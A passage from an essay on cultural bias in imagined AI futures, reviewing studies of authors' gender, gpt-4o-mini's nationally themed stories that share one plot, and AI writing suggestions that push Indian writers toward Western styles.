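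This is good evidence that groups of authors can differ persistently in whose lives they describe, which is one of the four questions for every vision of the future. But it is not an experiment, and publishers may have preferred domestic novels from women and sea stories from men. Those preferences would partly explain a difference that readers attribute to the author. A publisher who expects an African novelist to write about ancestors could have the same effect.

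Men wrote all ten of the influential texts about AI, so from Underwood and colleagues' results alone, one would expect women to take up less room in them. This is hard to check in an essay with hardly any characters, but researchers could adapt the method by listing who or what performs each action in a scenario. They could count how often it is a company, a president, an AI system, a household or a village, and compare scenarios by different groups of authors.

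The results for novels also suggest that such a count would be more likely to find differences in proportion than complete absences, since men did write about women, but less. A Californian scenario may well mention grandparents, so it is more useful to measure how much space they get than to check whether they appear.

### Language models as authors

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers wanted to know whether a language model trained largely on Anglo-American texts could write stories that suited other nationalities. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, for a 1,500-word story for each of 236 nationalities, such as a "potential Kenyan story". They repeated each request 50 times, producing 11,800 stories.

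The stories contained suitable national symbols and themes, but overwhelmingly shared one plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by rediscovering tradition and organizing community events. Rettberg and Wigers consider this structural sameness a form of bias, separate from the stereotypes that researchers more often look for.

The plot is almost the opposite of what critics of Silicon Valley would predict. A company in San Francisco made the model, yet the typical hero of its stories does not found a start-up, leave home or get rich. In these stories, change is a threat and a festival puts things right. So the values in a model's stories need not be those of the people who built it. Part of the reason may be that asking for a story by nationality invites folklore. Training a model to avoid offence could also lead it to write about small conflicts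 that end well. Asking the same model for stories without naming a nationality, or for stories set after AGI, would help to separate these explanations.

The Kenyan stories have much the same plot as the French and Canadian ones, so they are not evidence of a communal African imagination, although someone who read only the Kenyan stories could easily think they were. Critics looking for relational alternatives to Californian individualism should be particularly careful, because a language model can generate as many as they want.

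OpenAI's models have improved greatly since gpt-4o-mini, so a result from that one small model may not apply to newer ones. A more capable model could vary its plots more. It could also repeat a different plot, which readers would notice only after comparing hundreds of its stories.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions that they could accept or reject as they typed. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles, affecting both what they wrote about and how they wrote. They also improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians'.

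The paper illustrates how this can happen with a question about the writer's favourite celebrity, for which the suggested answer is Sylvester Stallone. An Indian writer thinking of a Bollywood actor would have to ignore the suggestion and type the actor's name in full. Having to correct more suggestions would also explain the smaller gain in efficiency. A single suggestion matters little, but someone writing a long essay will see hundreds, and accepting is the easiest choice each time.

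Because the researchers controlled whether people saw suggestions, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause than any comparison of published visions. However, it identifies the effect of a tool rather than of an upbringing. Silicon Valley can therefore also influence visions of the future through the software people write with, so an essayist in Pune with no links to California could still write a more Californian essay.

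Gpt-4o-mini added local details to a standard plot when someone named a country, while the suggestions in the Indian experiment made local writing less distinctive. Both effects make it harder to infer a writer's background from the finished text. If an Indian scenario and an American one look alike in 2026, the writers may agree, or they may have used the same assistant.

The Future of Life Institute's contest entries and the stories in African Digital Futures are more useful because they predate ChatGPT, so it could not have influenced them. A new contest could test that influence by inviting entrants from several countries to describe 2045 and randomly assigning them to write with or without a language model. Readers who did not know who wrote each entry would then guess the writer's country. If they guessed well for the unassisted entries and badly for the others, the model would have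 removed differences that the entrants would otherwise have expressed.
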